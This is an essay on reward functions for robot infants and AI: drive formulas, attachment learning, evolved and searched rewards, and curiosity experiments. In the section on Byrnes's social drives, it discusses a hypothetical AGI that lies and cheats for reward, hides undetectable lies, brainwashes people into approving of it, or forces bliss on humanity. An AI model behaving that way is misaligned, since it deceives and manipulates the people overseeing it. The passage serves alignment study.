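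Harlow's monkeys did something similar when they ran to the cloth mother and then went back to look at the bear. Comfort in this design supports curiosity, because being able to calm down lets the robot approach stranger things. Cañamero and Hiolle compared a "needy" robot, which readily asked for help, with an "independent" one that asked less often. They also built a version that moved between the two depending on how responsive its caregiver was. A caregiver can therefore influence how such a robot explores by being more or less responsive, without rewarding any particular discovery.

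### What attention is worth on the play mat

A shortfall of attention can go into the drive formula like any other need. If a caregiver is present, the robot infant's drive before it shakes the rattle is

√(4² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 5.39

and its drive afterwards is

√(5² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 5.92.

The reward is 5.39 − 5.92 = −0.53, compared with −0.83 when only energy and warmth counted. The caregiver's attention makes up for about a third of the loss.

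So far, attention counts as much as energy. A designer can change this by multiplying the squared attention shortfall by a weight, w:

D = √(energy² + warmth² + w × attention²)

With a weight of 3, the drive is √37 before and after the step, so the reward is 0. With any higher weight, the robot gets a positive reward for shaking the rattle.

The robot might still do better elsewhere. Suppose staying on its charger would have cut its energy shortfall from 4 to 3 and left its attention shortfall at 2.

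| Weight on attention | Reward for staying on the charger | Reward for shaking the rattle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.43 |

If the robot looks only one step ahead, it stays on the charger when the weight on attention is below about 5.3 and goes to the rattle when it is above. A high enough weight can make it let its battery die. Suppose the battery dies at an energy shortfall of 10, and the robot has reached 9 with its attention shortfall back at 2. At a weight of 10, it earns a reward of 0.77 for charging and 0.49 for another shake, so it charges. At a weight of 15, it earns 0.71 for charging and 1.11 for another shake, so it shakes the rattle and the battery dies. In this situation, the robot switches from charging to shaking at a weight of 12.

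Attention is also a poor guide to good behaviour, because a caregiver who rushes over to stop the robot is also giving it attention. Suppose the robot bangs the rattle against its charger, uses the same unit of energy, and gets so much attention that the shortfall falls from 2 to 0. At a weight of 1, its reward is −0.45, compared with −0.53 for shaking the rattle. Banging earns the higher reward at every weight above 0. To tell a scolding from praise, the robot needs a drive that depends on what the caregiver thinks of it.

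### Minsky's attachment learning

Minsky argues that a mother's praise or blame can change a child's goals as well as her actions. His example is a child called Carol, who is playing with mud and wants to fill a cup. She tries a fork, which fails, and then a spoon, which works, so she learns by trial and error how to reach a goal she already had. If a stranger scolds her for playing there, she becomes frightened and runs to her mother, and afterwards she may avoid the place. But if her mother scolds her, she feels ashamed of having wanted to play with mud. If her mother praises her instead, she feels proud, and the goal becomes more important to her.

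In Minsky's account, children learn how to achieve their goals through trial and error, but they learn which goals to pursue from the praise or blame of people they are attached to. He calls such a person an "imprimer" rather than a "caregiver" because a child can become attached to people who give it no physical care, including other children.

He thought that ordinary learning could not do this job. A child who wants to fill a cup can learn to look for a spoon, because finding one serves the goal she already has. But goals learned this way always serve older ones, so this kind of learning can't explain how a child acquires new top-level values.

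Minsky gave no formula, but a simple version of his idea might work like this. The robot keeps a list of goals, each with a priority, and gets a reward equal to that priority when it achieves the goal. "Shake the rattle" starts at 0.2. When an attachment figure praises the robot for shaking, the priority rises to 0.7, and the robot then gets 0.7 for every shake, whether or not anyone is in the room. With the teacher's button, by contrast, the value of shaking halved each time nobody pressed the button.

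Praise from just anyone must not raise the priority of a robot's goal. In Minsky's sketch, praise raises a goal's priority only if it comes from an imprimer, a person to whom the child is attached. He reasoned that strangers who could change a child's highest goals could get the child to do whatever they wanted, and that evolution would have favoured children who resisted. He conceded that compliments from strangers have some effect on most people, and thought that cults and celebrities may exploit the mechanism by quickly creating a feeling of attachment. A robot with attachment learning would have the same weakness, because anyone who could get it to form an attachment could then change its goals.

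Minsky compared parents who worry about their children's friends to Arthur Samuel, whose 1950s checkers program learned from the games it played. Games against weak players made the program worse, so Samuel eventually let it learn only from records of championship games. The engineers of a robot kindergarten would similarly have to decide whom their robots could become attached to.

Working out which goal the praise or criticism was for is also difficult. Carol's mother complained about the state of her clothes and face, so Carol might conclude that her mistake was filling cups, playing with mud or getting dirty. Minsky calls this problem credit assignment and discusses it for trial and error, where a child has to work out that the spoon mattered and her shoes did not. It seems at least as hard for goals, because nobody can see them.

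When Minsky discusses children without an attachment figure, he mostly describes those who lose one for a time. He quotes Bowlby's account of how a small child separated from its mother first protests, then despairs and finally becomes detached. If the separation was not too long, the child becomes attached again when she returns, but is acutely anxious about losing her again. In young rhesus monkeys, researchers could still detect the effects of a six-day separation two years later, and longer separations did more harm.

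Older children cope better because they have built a mental model of the absent person and can ask themselves what she would think. Minsky suggests that this model develops into what we call a conscience. Eventually a child may learn to operate the model directly, by praising and blaming itself, and may even replace the values it started with.

Minsky's theory implies that a child who never had an imprimer could still get better at satisfying hunger or curiosity, but would have no way to acquire new values of the highest kind and no model from which a conscience could grow. Children raised in institutions offer some evidence on this. An infant with nobody to attach to might also attach to an object, as Harlow's monkeys did to cloth mothers, but an object can't praise or blame the infant.

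Minsky knew of no brain research that had found the machinery, and he ended the chapter by warning that his ideas about imprimers might be wrong.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, has proposed in more detail how approval might work as a reward. His account, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. Barto's critic would belong to the steering subsystem.

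In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, posted on 8 July 2026, Byrnes asks what would happen if engineers put versions of the human social drives into a machine. He has in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns the way the brain does and could become far more capable than people. In his scenario, someone has already built such a machine, and it lies and cheats to get its reward. The programmers ask him what reward function they should write.

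Two of the four drives he describes apply to friends, meaning anyone the learner regards favourably. The other two are the same drives with the sign reversed, applied to enemies.

| | Depends on how the other person feels | Depends on how they feel when thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: positive if the friend feels pleasure, negative if the friend suffers | Approval Reward: positive if the friend thinks well of the learner, negative if not |
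| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: positive if the enemy suffers | Provocation Reward: positive if the learner annoys the enemy |

Byrnes would have the machine treat everyone as a friend, which would leave it with no capacity for spite. He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough to make it stand up to bullies, but he worries that it might be worse at simulating the feelings of people who feel spite.

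Yoshida and Man's agents, which counted half of a partner's hunger as their own, had a very simple version of Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward is closer to what Minsky described. In Byrnes's account, it makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. It also leads to pride, because people find it rewarding to imagine the approval of someone they admire, even when that person is absent. The learner first gets an ordinary reward when a friend approves, and the feeling then extends to imagined friends and finally to the learner's picture of itself. Byrnes therefore doesn't need a special mechanism that promotes goals, as Minsky did.

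To build this, an engineer would first need a model that represents human emotions, with labels that the reward code can read. A brain or a neural network learns its concepts from scratch, so the concept "this person is pleased with me" starts out as one unlabelled pattern among many. The machine would also have to use these concepts whenever it noticed or thought about people, and the right thoughts would have to trigger the reward. For the labels, Byrnes leans towards inspecting the network's internal patterns to find out what they represent. No one yet has a full model of human emotions to compare them with.

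Neither Kismet nor the robot on the play mat has anything like Approval Reward, which depends on the machine's estimate of what a person feels. A camera can detect a face turned towards the robot, and software can classify a smile, but someone who smiles politely at a broken vase should not trigger the reward.

### Would sympathy lead to forced bliss?

Byrnes raises several objections to his own proposal, and argues some of them out in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

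Sympathy Reward by itself would be disastrous in a very capable machine. The machine earns reward when people feel pleasure, so it would try to maximize their pleasure. The most effective way might be to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Or the machine might kill everyone and fill the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. Most people would hate either outcome, but the reward would be very high. Yoshida and Man's agents could help a partner only by feeding it, so their simulation could not reveal this problem.

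Approval Reward is supposed to keep a machine from drugging people into permanent bliss against their will by making it take pride in respecting their preferences. Byrnes thinks human behavior offers some support for this, since people feel sympathy yet do not normally force others into such a state.

His pessimist replies that sympathy could prevail slowly. A machine that wanted both universal bliss and to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted universal bliss. It might not notice it was doing this, just as human cultures drift without anyone planning it. The optimist answers that a single, very capable machine would have more foresight than a culture, and would see the drift and disapprove of it.

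The optimist also argues that some intermediate weight on Sympathy Reward should affect what the machine does without taking over, since an extremely strong reward overrides everything else and an extremely weak one has no effect. On the play mat, the robot leaves its charger for company at weights above about 5.3 and still recharges in time at weights below 12. But we could calculate that range only because we had chosen the numbers and knew when the battery would die. The pessimist accepts that a good setting probably exists, and Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to find it.

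### Approval when nobody can catch you

Another objection is that approval keeps people honest only because others might find them out. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because it could happen. A machine much more capable than its makers could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so the fear of shame would no longer restrain it. It might also seek approval by brainwashing people into adoring it. Approval Reward would then work only among equals, who can catch and shame each other.

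The optimist replies that people also care about the approval of those who cannot catch them. Someone may want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Minsky similarly thought that a person could become attached to a fictional hero or a god. He went further and argued that even our attachments to real people are attachments to the models we make of them.

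Byrnes also examines his own honesty. He dislikes the thought of being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, but he is happy to disagree with people in public and annoy them if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he is motivated by pride in being honest and correct. Fear of being caught would not be enough to keep a machine honest, since the machine would wait until it had a really good plan.

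The pessimist doubts that pride can last without real approval and shame, because people who live without social contact or with unchecked power tend to start behaving strangely or badly. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee still had to deal with voters, colleagues and foreign governments.

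When the teacher left the play mat, the robot either forgot what it had been praised for or remembered it along with its mistakes. Byrnes describes a similar dilemma for his machine and has found no option he is comfortable with.

He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. He distinguishes two ways to become proud of something. Someone might become a proud wine expert because the people they admire love wine, or because they love wine themselves and therefore come to admire other people who do. He distrusts the first route for machines because a machine can win people's approval by seeming honest without being honest, and seeming honest is easier to learn.

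He prefers to start with a dislike of being confused, which is close to curiosity. He thinks this dislike, combined with Approval Reward, made him proud of working things out and telling people the truth, and he hopes it could do the same for a machine. He expects this plan to fail but favours it because he thinks the others are worse. Much of his evidence is his own personality, as he more or less acknowledges.

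### The wrong friends

A social drive also has to apply to the right beings. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. These detectors reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies. A machine might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears that it should have spent on people.

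Animals make such mistakes easily. Minsky describes the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's finding that newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, whether a cardboard box, a red balloon or Lorenz himself. Human babies also start with crude cues. In one experiment that Minsky cites, four-day-old babies looked longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, but not when she wore a scarf that hid her hair and the outline of her head.

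If the robot measures attention with a face detector, a tablet left on the play mat showing a smiling face will reduce its attention shortfall to 0 and keep it there. The robot will have no reason to look for a caregiver, and its designers may not notice because the drive appears to be satisfied. A better detector would help with the tablet, and Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to be able to recognise human faces and speech. He would tune the machine's drives to people only. He reasons that most people want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them, and the machine could act on that wish.

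Good detectors would not remove the problem entirely, because sympathy also depends on what the learner finds comfortable. People often avoid thinking about someone's suffering because the thought is unpleasant, and Byrnes attributes this to the same drive that makes them care. A robot with Sympathy Reward would receive a negative reward whenever it thought about a caregiver in pain. It could stop the negative reward by helping her or by learning to think of her as something without feelings.

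## Reward functions found by evolution or automated search

The designer of a robot infant must choose many numbers for its reward function, such as the weight on curiosity, the weight on attention, and the exponent for combining bodily needs. Small changes to any of these can determine whether the robot plays or recharges. The designer could avoid guessing by letting many robots learn with different reward functions and keeping the function whose robots perform best.

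Natural selection has given animals built-in rewards for things that help them survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth and play. As Asterisk explains, a reward for survival or reproduction itself would arrive too late to learn from, because the animal would already be dead or have failed to mate. The built-in rewards differ between species, so a beaver might find it rewarding to pick up sticks.

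### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition in 2010. The designer starts with a particular learner, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness measure, F, which scores a whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is then

R* = the candidate R with the highest average F(h)

where h is everything that happens in one lifetime when the learner uses R. The average covers all the environments, weighted by how likely each one is, as well as the luck within each lifetime. The learner tries to maximise R and receives no information about F.

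On the play mat, suppose the designer wants to combine bodily needs with curiosity but doesn't know how much curiosity should count. Each candidate has the form

r = (fall in drive) + w × (learning progress)

so shaking the rattle earns −0.83 + 0.10w. The designer tries weights of 0, 5 and 10 in a hundred simulated homes, where people sometimes move the charger, and measures how many days each robot lasts before its battery dies. Perhaps the robots without curiosity last 20 days on average, because they never learn their way around. Those with a weight of 5 last 26 days, and those with a weight of 10 last 23 because they play for too long. The search keeps the weight of 5, and the reward for shaking the rattle is −0.33.

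A candidate reward function can copy the fitness measure. If fitness is the number of offspring, for example, the copy gives a reward of 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. As long as the copy is among the candidates, the optimal reward function's average fitness is at least as high as the copy's. It can be higher, even though rewarding births might seem to be the best way to produce offspring.

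### Playing with empty boxes

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four connected rooms. Two boxes stayed in two of the four outer corners for the learner's whole life. A closed box always contained food. When the learner opened a box, it was half-open for one step, and the learner had to eat at once or lose the food. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The learner was full for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time. Its fitness was the number of meals it ate.

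The researchers tried 54,000 candidate reward functions, which could depend only on the learner's hunger and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open. In one version of the experiment, the learner lived for 10,000 steps. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000.

In both versions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best function that rewarded only eating. In the version where food appeared late, the best function gave a reward of 0.5 when the learner was full and both boxes were open, and 0.3 when it was full and one box was open. A hungry learner always received a penalty, but a smaller one when a box was half-open, so opening a box was its best option. The learner kept opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, and by the time food appeared it already knew the way to both.

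The best reward function also changed how the learner ate. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took fewer, so the learner went back and forth between them. Learners rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. With some of the other candidate reward functions, learners kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

A reward for eating would have been enough if the learner had a long life, an unchanging world and an algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy. The extra reward for opening boxes compensated for its short life. Since the optimal reward function depends on the learner's limitations, engineers who give a robot a better learning algorithm might have to search for its reward function again.

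In a second experiment, the reward function made up for a different limitation. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see the worm only from the same square. It planned as if it could see everything relevant, so its model predicted food where it had eaten before. With a reward only for eating, the bird got stuck in most of its lifetimes and did much worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function also rewarded actions the bird had not taken recently in its current situation. This made the bird search the corridors systematically, and it ate several orders of magnitude more worms than with the eating reward alone.

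Engineers often add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. These wouldn't have been enough in either experiment, because they have the same effect as starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience gradually erases. The learner with the boxes had to stay interested for 10,000 steps without food, and the bird had to keep exploring all its life.

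Because the researchers averaged each result over 200 sampled worlds, the search in the version with late food took at least 216 billion steps (54,000 × 200 × 20,000). A physical robot taking one step per second would need almost 7,000 years to complete them.

### Creatures that inherit an evaluation

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let reward functions evolve in a simulation without calculating a fitness score. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original publication had left out many of its settings. Creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. A creature dies if its energy or health reaches zero, and one with enough energy can reproduce.

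Each creature has two neural networks. The action network chooses its movements and changes as the creature learns. The evaluation network converts what the creature senses into a single number for how good its situation is. The creature inherits this network from its parent, with occasional mutations, and it stays the same for life. The reward is the change in the evaluation:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

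If eating a plant raises a creature's evaluation of its situation from 0.4 to 0.7, the creature becomes more likely to repeat what it did. A creature whose evaluation rises when it sees a carnivore will learn to approach carnivores, so it will probably have few descendants.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each type of creature 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps, and recorded how long it took for all the creatures to die.

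| Type of creature | Average survival of the population |
|---|---|
| Learns and evolves | 1,075 steps |
| Learns but does not evolve | 1,015 steps |
| Fixed random networks | 905 steps |
| Moves at random | 864 steps |
| Evolves but does not learn | 837 steps |

Evolution added only about 60 steps to learning. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added about 200, so the design of the learner mattered more here than whether its evaluation had evolved. But 2,000 steps is little time for evolution, and Ackley and Littman reported effects that appeared only over millions of steps.

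One of these effects, called shielding, can keep evolution from producing a good reward function. Creatures born with a good action network behave well from the start, so a bad evaluation network does them little harm and natural selection cannot remove it. A robot that inherited a bad evaluation network could behave well until it had to learn something new.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an animal that learns needs at least one innate way to tell whether a change in its behaviour is an improvement. If it had to learn every such evaluation, it would need another evaluation to guide that learning, and so on without end.

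Batali and Grundy also thought that Ackley and Littman had made the problem too easy. The evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these directly determined whether the creature reproduced or died. They therefore built abstract worlds with 16 situations, each of which raised, lowered or did not affect fitness. Their agents received only a code for the situation, with no indication of which parts of the code mattered. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved fairly accurate evaluations. But the evaluations also tended to misrepresent the world systematically, and the distortions often made the agents behave better. The extra reward for opening boxes similarly helped the learner because it overstated the immediate benefit of an empty box.

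### Robots that exchange genes

The Cyber Rodents were physical robots that used this idea. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya describes them as 22 centimetres long, with two wheels, a camera and a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs. They couldn't build new robots, so they reproduced in software by sending each other copies of their "genes" over an infrared link.

In one experiment, the reward stayed the same and evolution changed only the learning algorithm's settings, such as how fast the robot learned and how much it explored. Every robot was rewarded for catching battery packs. After the robots had spent some time learning, the researchers counted how many packs each one caught, then combined and mutated the genes of the best to produce the next generation. They did this in simulation and later confirmed that the evolved settings helped the physical robots learn.

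The project was also meant to find out whether a colony of robots could acquire its own reward functions (Doya, 2019), so the genes included the weights of networks that computed the reward. In *Evolution of rewards and learning mechanisms in Cyber Rodents* (2011), the designers supplied rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions. The robots evolved additional rewards for the sight of battery packs and possible mates, which led them to approach both. A Cyber Rodent with these genes could find the sight of a battery pack rewarding before it had ever caught one, whereas the robot in the earlier charger example learned to value the sight of its charger during its own life.

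Evolution normally needs a large population, and robots are expensive. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, got around this by having each robot host several virtual agents that took turns controlling its body. The agents didn't exchange fitness scores. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) also uses no central evaluation of fitness. In its simulation, agents inherit a mutated copy of their parent's reward function, and selection happens only through births and through deaths from hunger or old age.

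A reward that seems obvious to a designer can work against evolution. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could decide when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. The better the agents learned, the less they reproduced, presumably because mating gained them no energy. Adding a reward for mating itself solved the problem.

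### A balance of rewards that changes with age

The best reward function for a robot may change as it ages. In principle, a search can find a whole schedule of rewards, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) tried this on two simulated tasks in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target square. In the second, it had to find a key in a corridor with three rooms and use it to get to a ball.

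The agent received a task reward for finishing, which was larger the faster it finished. Three smaller rewards represented stages of human development:

- agency, as in newborns: 1 if the agent's action moved it, turned it or changed what it was carrying
- novelty, as in older infants: 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of visits to the situation
- reactivity, as in adolescents: more reward the closer the agent was to the goal

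The total reward was

r = task + 0.003 × (α × agency + β × novelty + γ × reactivity)

The weights α, β and γ could change during training, while the task reward always counted in full. Each weight was set at five evenly spaced points in training and changed linearly between them, so 15 numbers described a schedule.

Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules. Each ran for 15 generations with up to 12 candidates at a time and trained an agent from scratch for every candidate. A schedule's fitness was its agent's average task reward after training, excluding the three bonuses. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then used the best schedule from each search to train ten agents with different random starting points, and compared them with agents trained on simpler rewards.

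| Reward during training | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule found by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Schedule found by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule found by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule found by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

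All four evolved schedules did better than the task reward alone on the first task, but the evidence is weak. The study includes no significance tests. The largest improvement, 0.076, is only about one and a half times its standard error if we treat the runs as independent. The ten test runs also included the random starting point that the search had used.

On the corridor task, three of the four schedules did worse than no bonuses. With two of them, seven of the ten agents scored zero. The search had evaluated each candidate with a single starting point, so it could easily pick a schedule that happened to work only with that one. Evolution contributed little, because the best candidate was already in the first generation. The CMA-ES and xNES searches arrived at schedules reported as identical, yet their agents scored 0.902 and 0.755. Either the bonuses differed in overall size or chance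 can produce a larger difference than the improvement on the first task.

The clearest result is that the hand-designed schedules did badly. The one modelled on human development scored zero on both tasks. They probably did badly because the agent could collect the bonuses for agency and reactivity at every step until it reached the goal, which ended the attempt. Finishing would then have reduced its total reward, just as docking did for the robot that received an extra 10 per step. All the evolved schedules gave novelty the most weight at the start, and none followed the human order. This is weak evidence about children, since a weight on agency is a very rough stand-in for what motivates a newborn.

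### Language models that write reward functions

These searches were practical because each candidate was a short list of numbers. A reward function can also be a program. Random changes to a program usually break it, but a language model can propose changes that make sense.

Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to write and revise reward functions. The model received a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and wrote a batch of reward functions as code. Each one trained a robot in simulation, and a separate score measured how well the robot did the task. Eureka then gave the model the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised batch. If one term had stayed constant, for example, the model might rescale or replace it.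 Eureka's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

This is the optimal reward framework with a language model choosing the candidates. It needs far fewer candidates than an exhaustive search, but it still needs a fitness measure. Eureka's tasks came with one, such as how far a robot had run. Many things people want from a robot can't be measured with a formula. REvolve (2025) therefore had people compare videos of agents trained on tasks such as driving a car, and used their choices as the fitness measure. These choices select the reward function instead of serving as the reward, so a robot could keep learning after people stop comparing videos.

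### Choosing the test

A designer who uses an automated search to find a reward function still has to choose a fitness measure. On the play mat, the search selected the weight of 5 because the designer measured fitness by counting days until the battery died. If the designer had counted how many objects the robot learned to use, the search might have selected the weight of 10, which would have made the reward for shaking the rattle +0.17 instead of −0.33.

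A fitness measure is often easier to choose than a reward function, because it can be a single score at the end of a lifetime and doesn't have to guide the learner along the way. This helps when success is easy to recognise, such as obtaining meals or battery packs. It helps much less with a robot infant, because there is no agreed measure of how well it has developed.

The choice of environments also affects which reward function works best. Singh and colleagues set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would get the learner more food than waiting. They also let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage play. Although nobody told the learner to play, the researchers had made play useful. If the boxes had closed immediately, the best reward function would probably have had the learner stay beside one box.

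Even a perfect search would produce a learner that pursues its evolved rewards rather than the fitness measure used to select them. The learner with the boxes received no reward for meals during the first half of its life, and it would have had the same reason to keep opening boxes if food had never appeared. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex, and many people now use contraception. A robot whose reward function evolved in simulated homes would keep that function in a real home, whether or not it still served the designer's purpose.

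Byrnes's categories of drives in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* suggest what a search is likely to leave out. The first category contains the drives a machine needs to become generally intelligent. These include curiosity and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people and language, since a machine with curiosity alone might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. The machine may need these drives only at the start, because once it understood the world, it could look for new information because it had learned that information is useful.

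The second category contains all other human drives, including hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require the social instincts, because some sociopaths can plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly without being motivated to act ethically. The third category is everything else a programmer could write, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account. He thinks such a reward would work well at first and then fail catastrophically once the machine could borrow the money or hack the bank.

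Byrnes expects developers to use the first and third categories by default, because those drives are easy to write and produce impressive results. Developers could add the social instincts only if they knew how these work in the brain, and nobody yet knows that in enough detail.

An automated search for reward functions could favor curiosity over sympathy. If the fitness measure counts only completed tasks, the search will keep curiosity when it helps with the tasks, but it will not select for sympathy unless sympathy helps too. Human ancestors lived in groups, where how they treated others affected their own chances of having children. A robot that grows up alone in a simulated room is under no such pressure. Designers could add other agents to the room and include their welfare in the fitness measure, but they would have to decide how to measure welfare, and a search with billions of trials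 is very likely to find flaws in that measure.

Byrnes has called for a field of research devoted to reward function design. He complains that a reinforcement learning textbook may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest of its 300 pages on how to maximise it. He thinks neuroscientists who work on AI similarly neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he believes the brain computes its innate rewards. He wants researchers to work out how those rewards lead people to be kind, at least sometimes, and to invent rewards that no animal has. He says nobody yet knows how to write any innate drive that would reliably keep a very capable machine under control.

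## Whether curiosity is enough: experiments with robots and children

Curiosity is one of the easier human drives to write as a formula, so developers of robot infants will probably start with it. They disagree about whether it is enough. Some argue that a learner whose only reward is intrinsic will eventually become good at things worth doing, because skills such as grasping and walking let it learn so much else. Others argue that there is far too much to learn and most of it is useless, so bodily needs, teachers or built-in limits have to direct the learner.

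Curious robots do learn something, as the AIBO robot dog did on its play mat, but its designers had given it only five numbers to control and two suitable toys. To judge such an experiment, we need to know what else guided the learner towards useful skills.

### Why curiosity might need help

In a 2013 chapter on learning in the real world, Oudeyer, Adrien Baranes and Kaplan, who build curious robots themselves, argued that curiosity has to work with other constraints. Some of what a robot meets is unlearnable, like static. Its body can move in an enormous number of ways, and there is always something new it could get slightly better at, however pointless.

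A reward for learning progress keeps a robot from getting stuck on random static, but the number of possible movements is a harder problem. The robot has to try movements of one kind repeatedly before it can tell whether it is making progress with them. Suppose it divides the range of each control into four and needs 50 attempts in each resulting region to find out whether its predictions are improving. With five controls, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 regions, so it needs about 51,000 attempts, or 14 hours at one per second. With ten controls, it needs about 20 months. With 20 controls, fewer than many humanoids have, it needs 1.7 million years. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity saves time by dividing a region only after the robot has gained experience there, but the robot learns nothing about the many movements it never tries.

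Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan wanted the body to reduce the number of choices. If several joints move together, for example, the robot has fewer controls to explore. Maturation can also help, by starting with a simple body and making it more complicated later. Young infants see clearly only at close range and learn to control their shoulders before their fingers, so they have less to explore at first. A robot could similarly begin with most of its joints locked and unlock them as it improves.

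The remaining constraint is social guidance. A caregiver can demonstrate a movement or put a toy within reach, and the robot can explore from there. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of infants in the UK and Singapore, which suggests that eye contact helps babies decide which words are worth learning, possibly by synchronizing their brain activity with the speaker's. If this is right, a caregiver's gaze can direct learning without acting as a reward. Babies overhear a lot of speech, and because all of it is new, they could not use novelty alone to choose which part to work on.

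Children still play an active part in their learning. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, start by observing that infants create and select their learning experiences through their own activities. The two positions are compatible if curiosity guides children's choices among the options made available by their bodies, their age and the people around them.

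### Robots that learn to follow commands

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that curiosity had helped robots learn language. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, described the learning in the headline as "twice as fast". *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) reports the experiment.

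The researchers' robot existed only in simulation. It looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm with two joints, a very low-resolution camera and 16 touch sensors. In each trial it faced two objects and received a command, such as to touch the top of the yellow pillar. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120, which it could follow only by recombining words it had learned separately.

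The robot's reward at each step had three parts:

reward = r + η × (change in belief) + α × (randomness of movement)

The r term is extrinsic, and the robot received it only for achieving the goal in the command. The other two terms are intrinsic, and the constants η and α set their weights. To compute the change in belief, the program compares the robot's estimates of its situation before and after an observation. Larger revisions produce larger rewards, so familiar events bring less reward as the robot's model of the world improves.

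A simulated tutor gave the robot commands and, in a second voice, named what the robot had just done whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one. This voice carried no extrinsic reward, but labels for accidental actions are a lot of help to a language learner. People had also decided what counted as success, using criteria listed in a 2025 preprint by Tinker and colleagues. To "be near" an object, for example, the robot had to stay within six metres of it for five steps without touching it. A push to the left counted only if the wheels were turning slowly, so that the robot had to use its arm.

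Ten robots trained under each condition. The most curious ones earned the belief-change reward for everything they sensed, including the second voice.

| Robots | Length of training | Success on new commands |
|---|---|---|
| Curious, 180 possible commands | 60,000 epochs | 85.1% |
| Not curious, 180 possible commands | 60,000 epochs | 41% |
| Not curious, 180 possible commands | 120,000 epochs | 80.8% |
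| Curious, 48 possible commands | 60,000 epochs | 29% |

Curiosity roughly halved the training time. But the robots without it nearly caught up, and Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity is "not strictly necessary" for this kind of generalisation.

The experiment cannot show that curiosity is enough, because every robot also received a reward, r, for obeying the tutor. Without that reward, a robot might have learned how pillars fall over and what the voice calls each event, but it would have had no reason to obey.

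The robots in the last row of the table were fully curious, but their tutor used only four verbs, four colours and three shapes. They did worse on new commands than the robots with no curiosity but a richer vocabulary (29% against 41%). The two groups took different tests, so these figures are not exactly comparable. Still, how well a curious robot learned to generalise depended heavily on how much language its tutor used.

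Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and knocked things over. In *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a press release from the team's institute, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), Tinker says this play helped the robots learn faster. The experiment supports that only indirectly, because the researchers switched curiosity on and off but did not separately prevent play.

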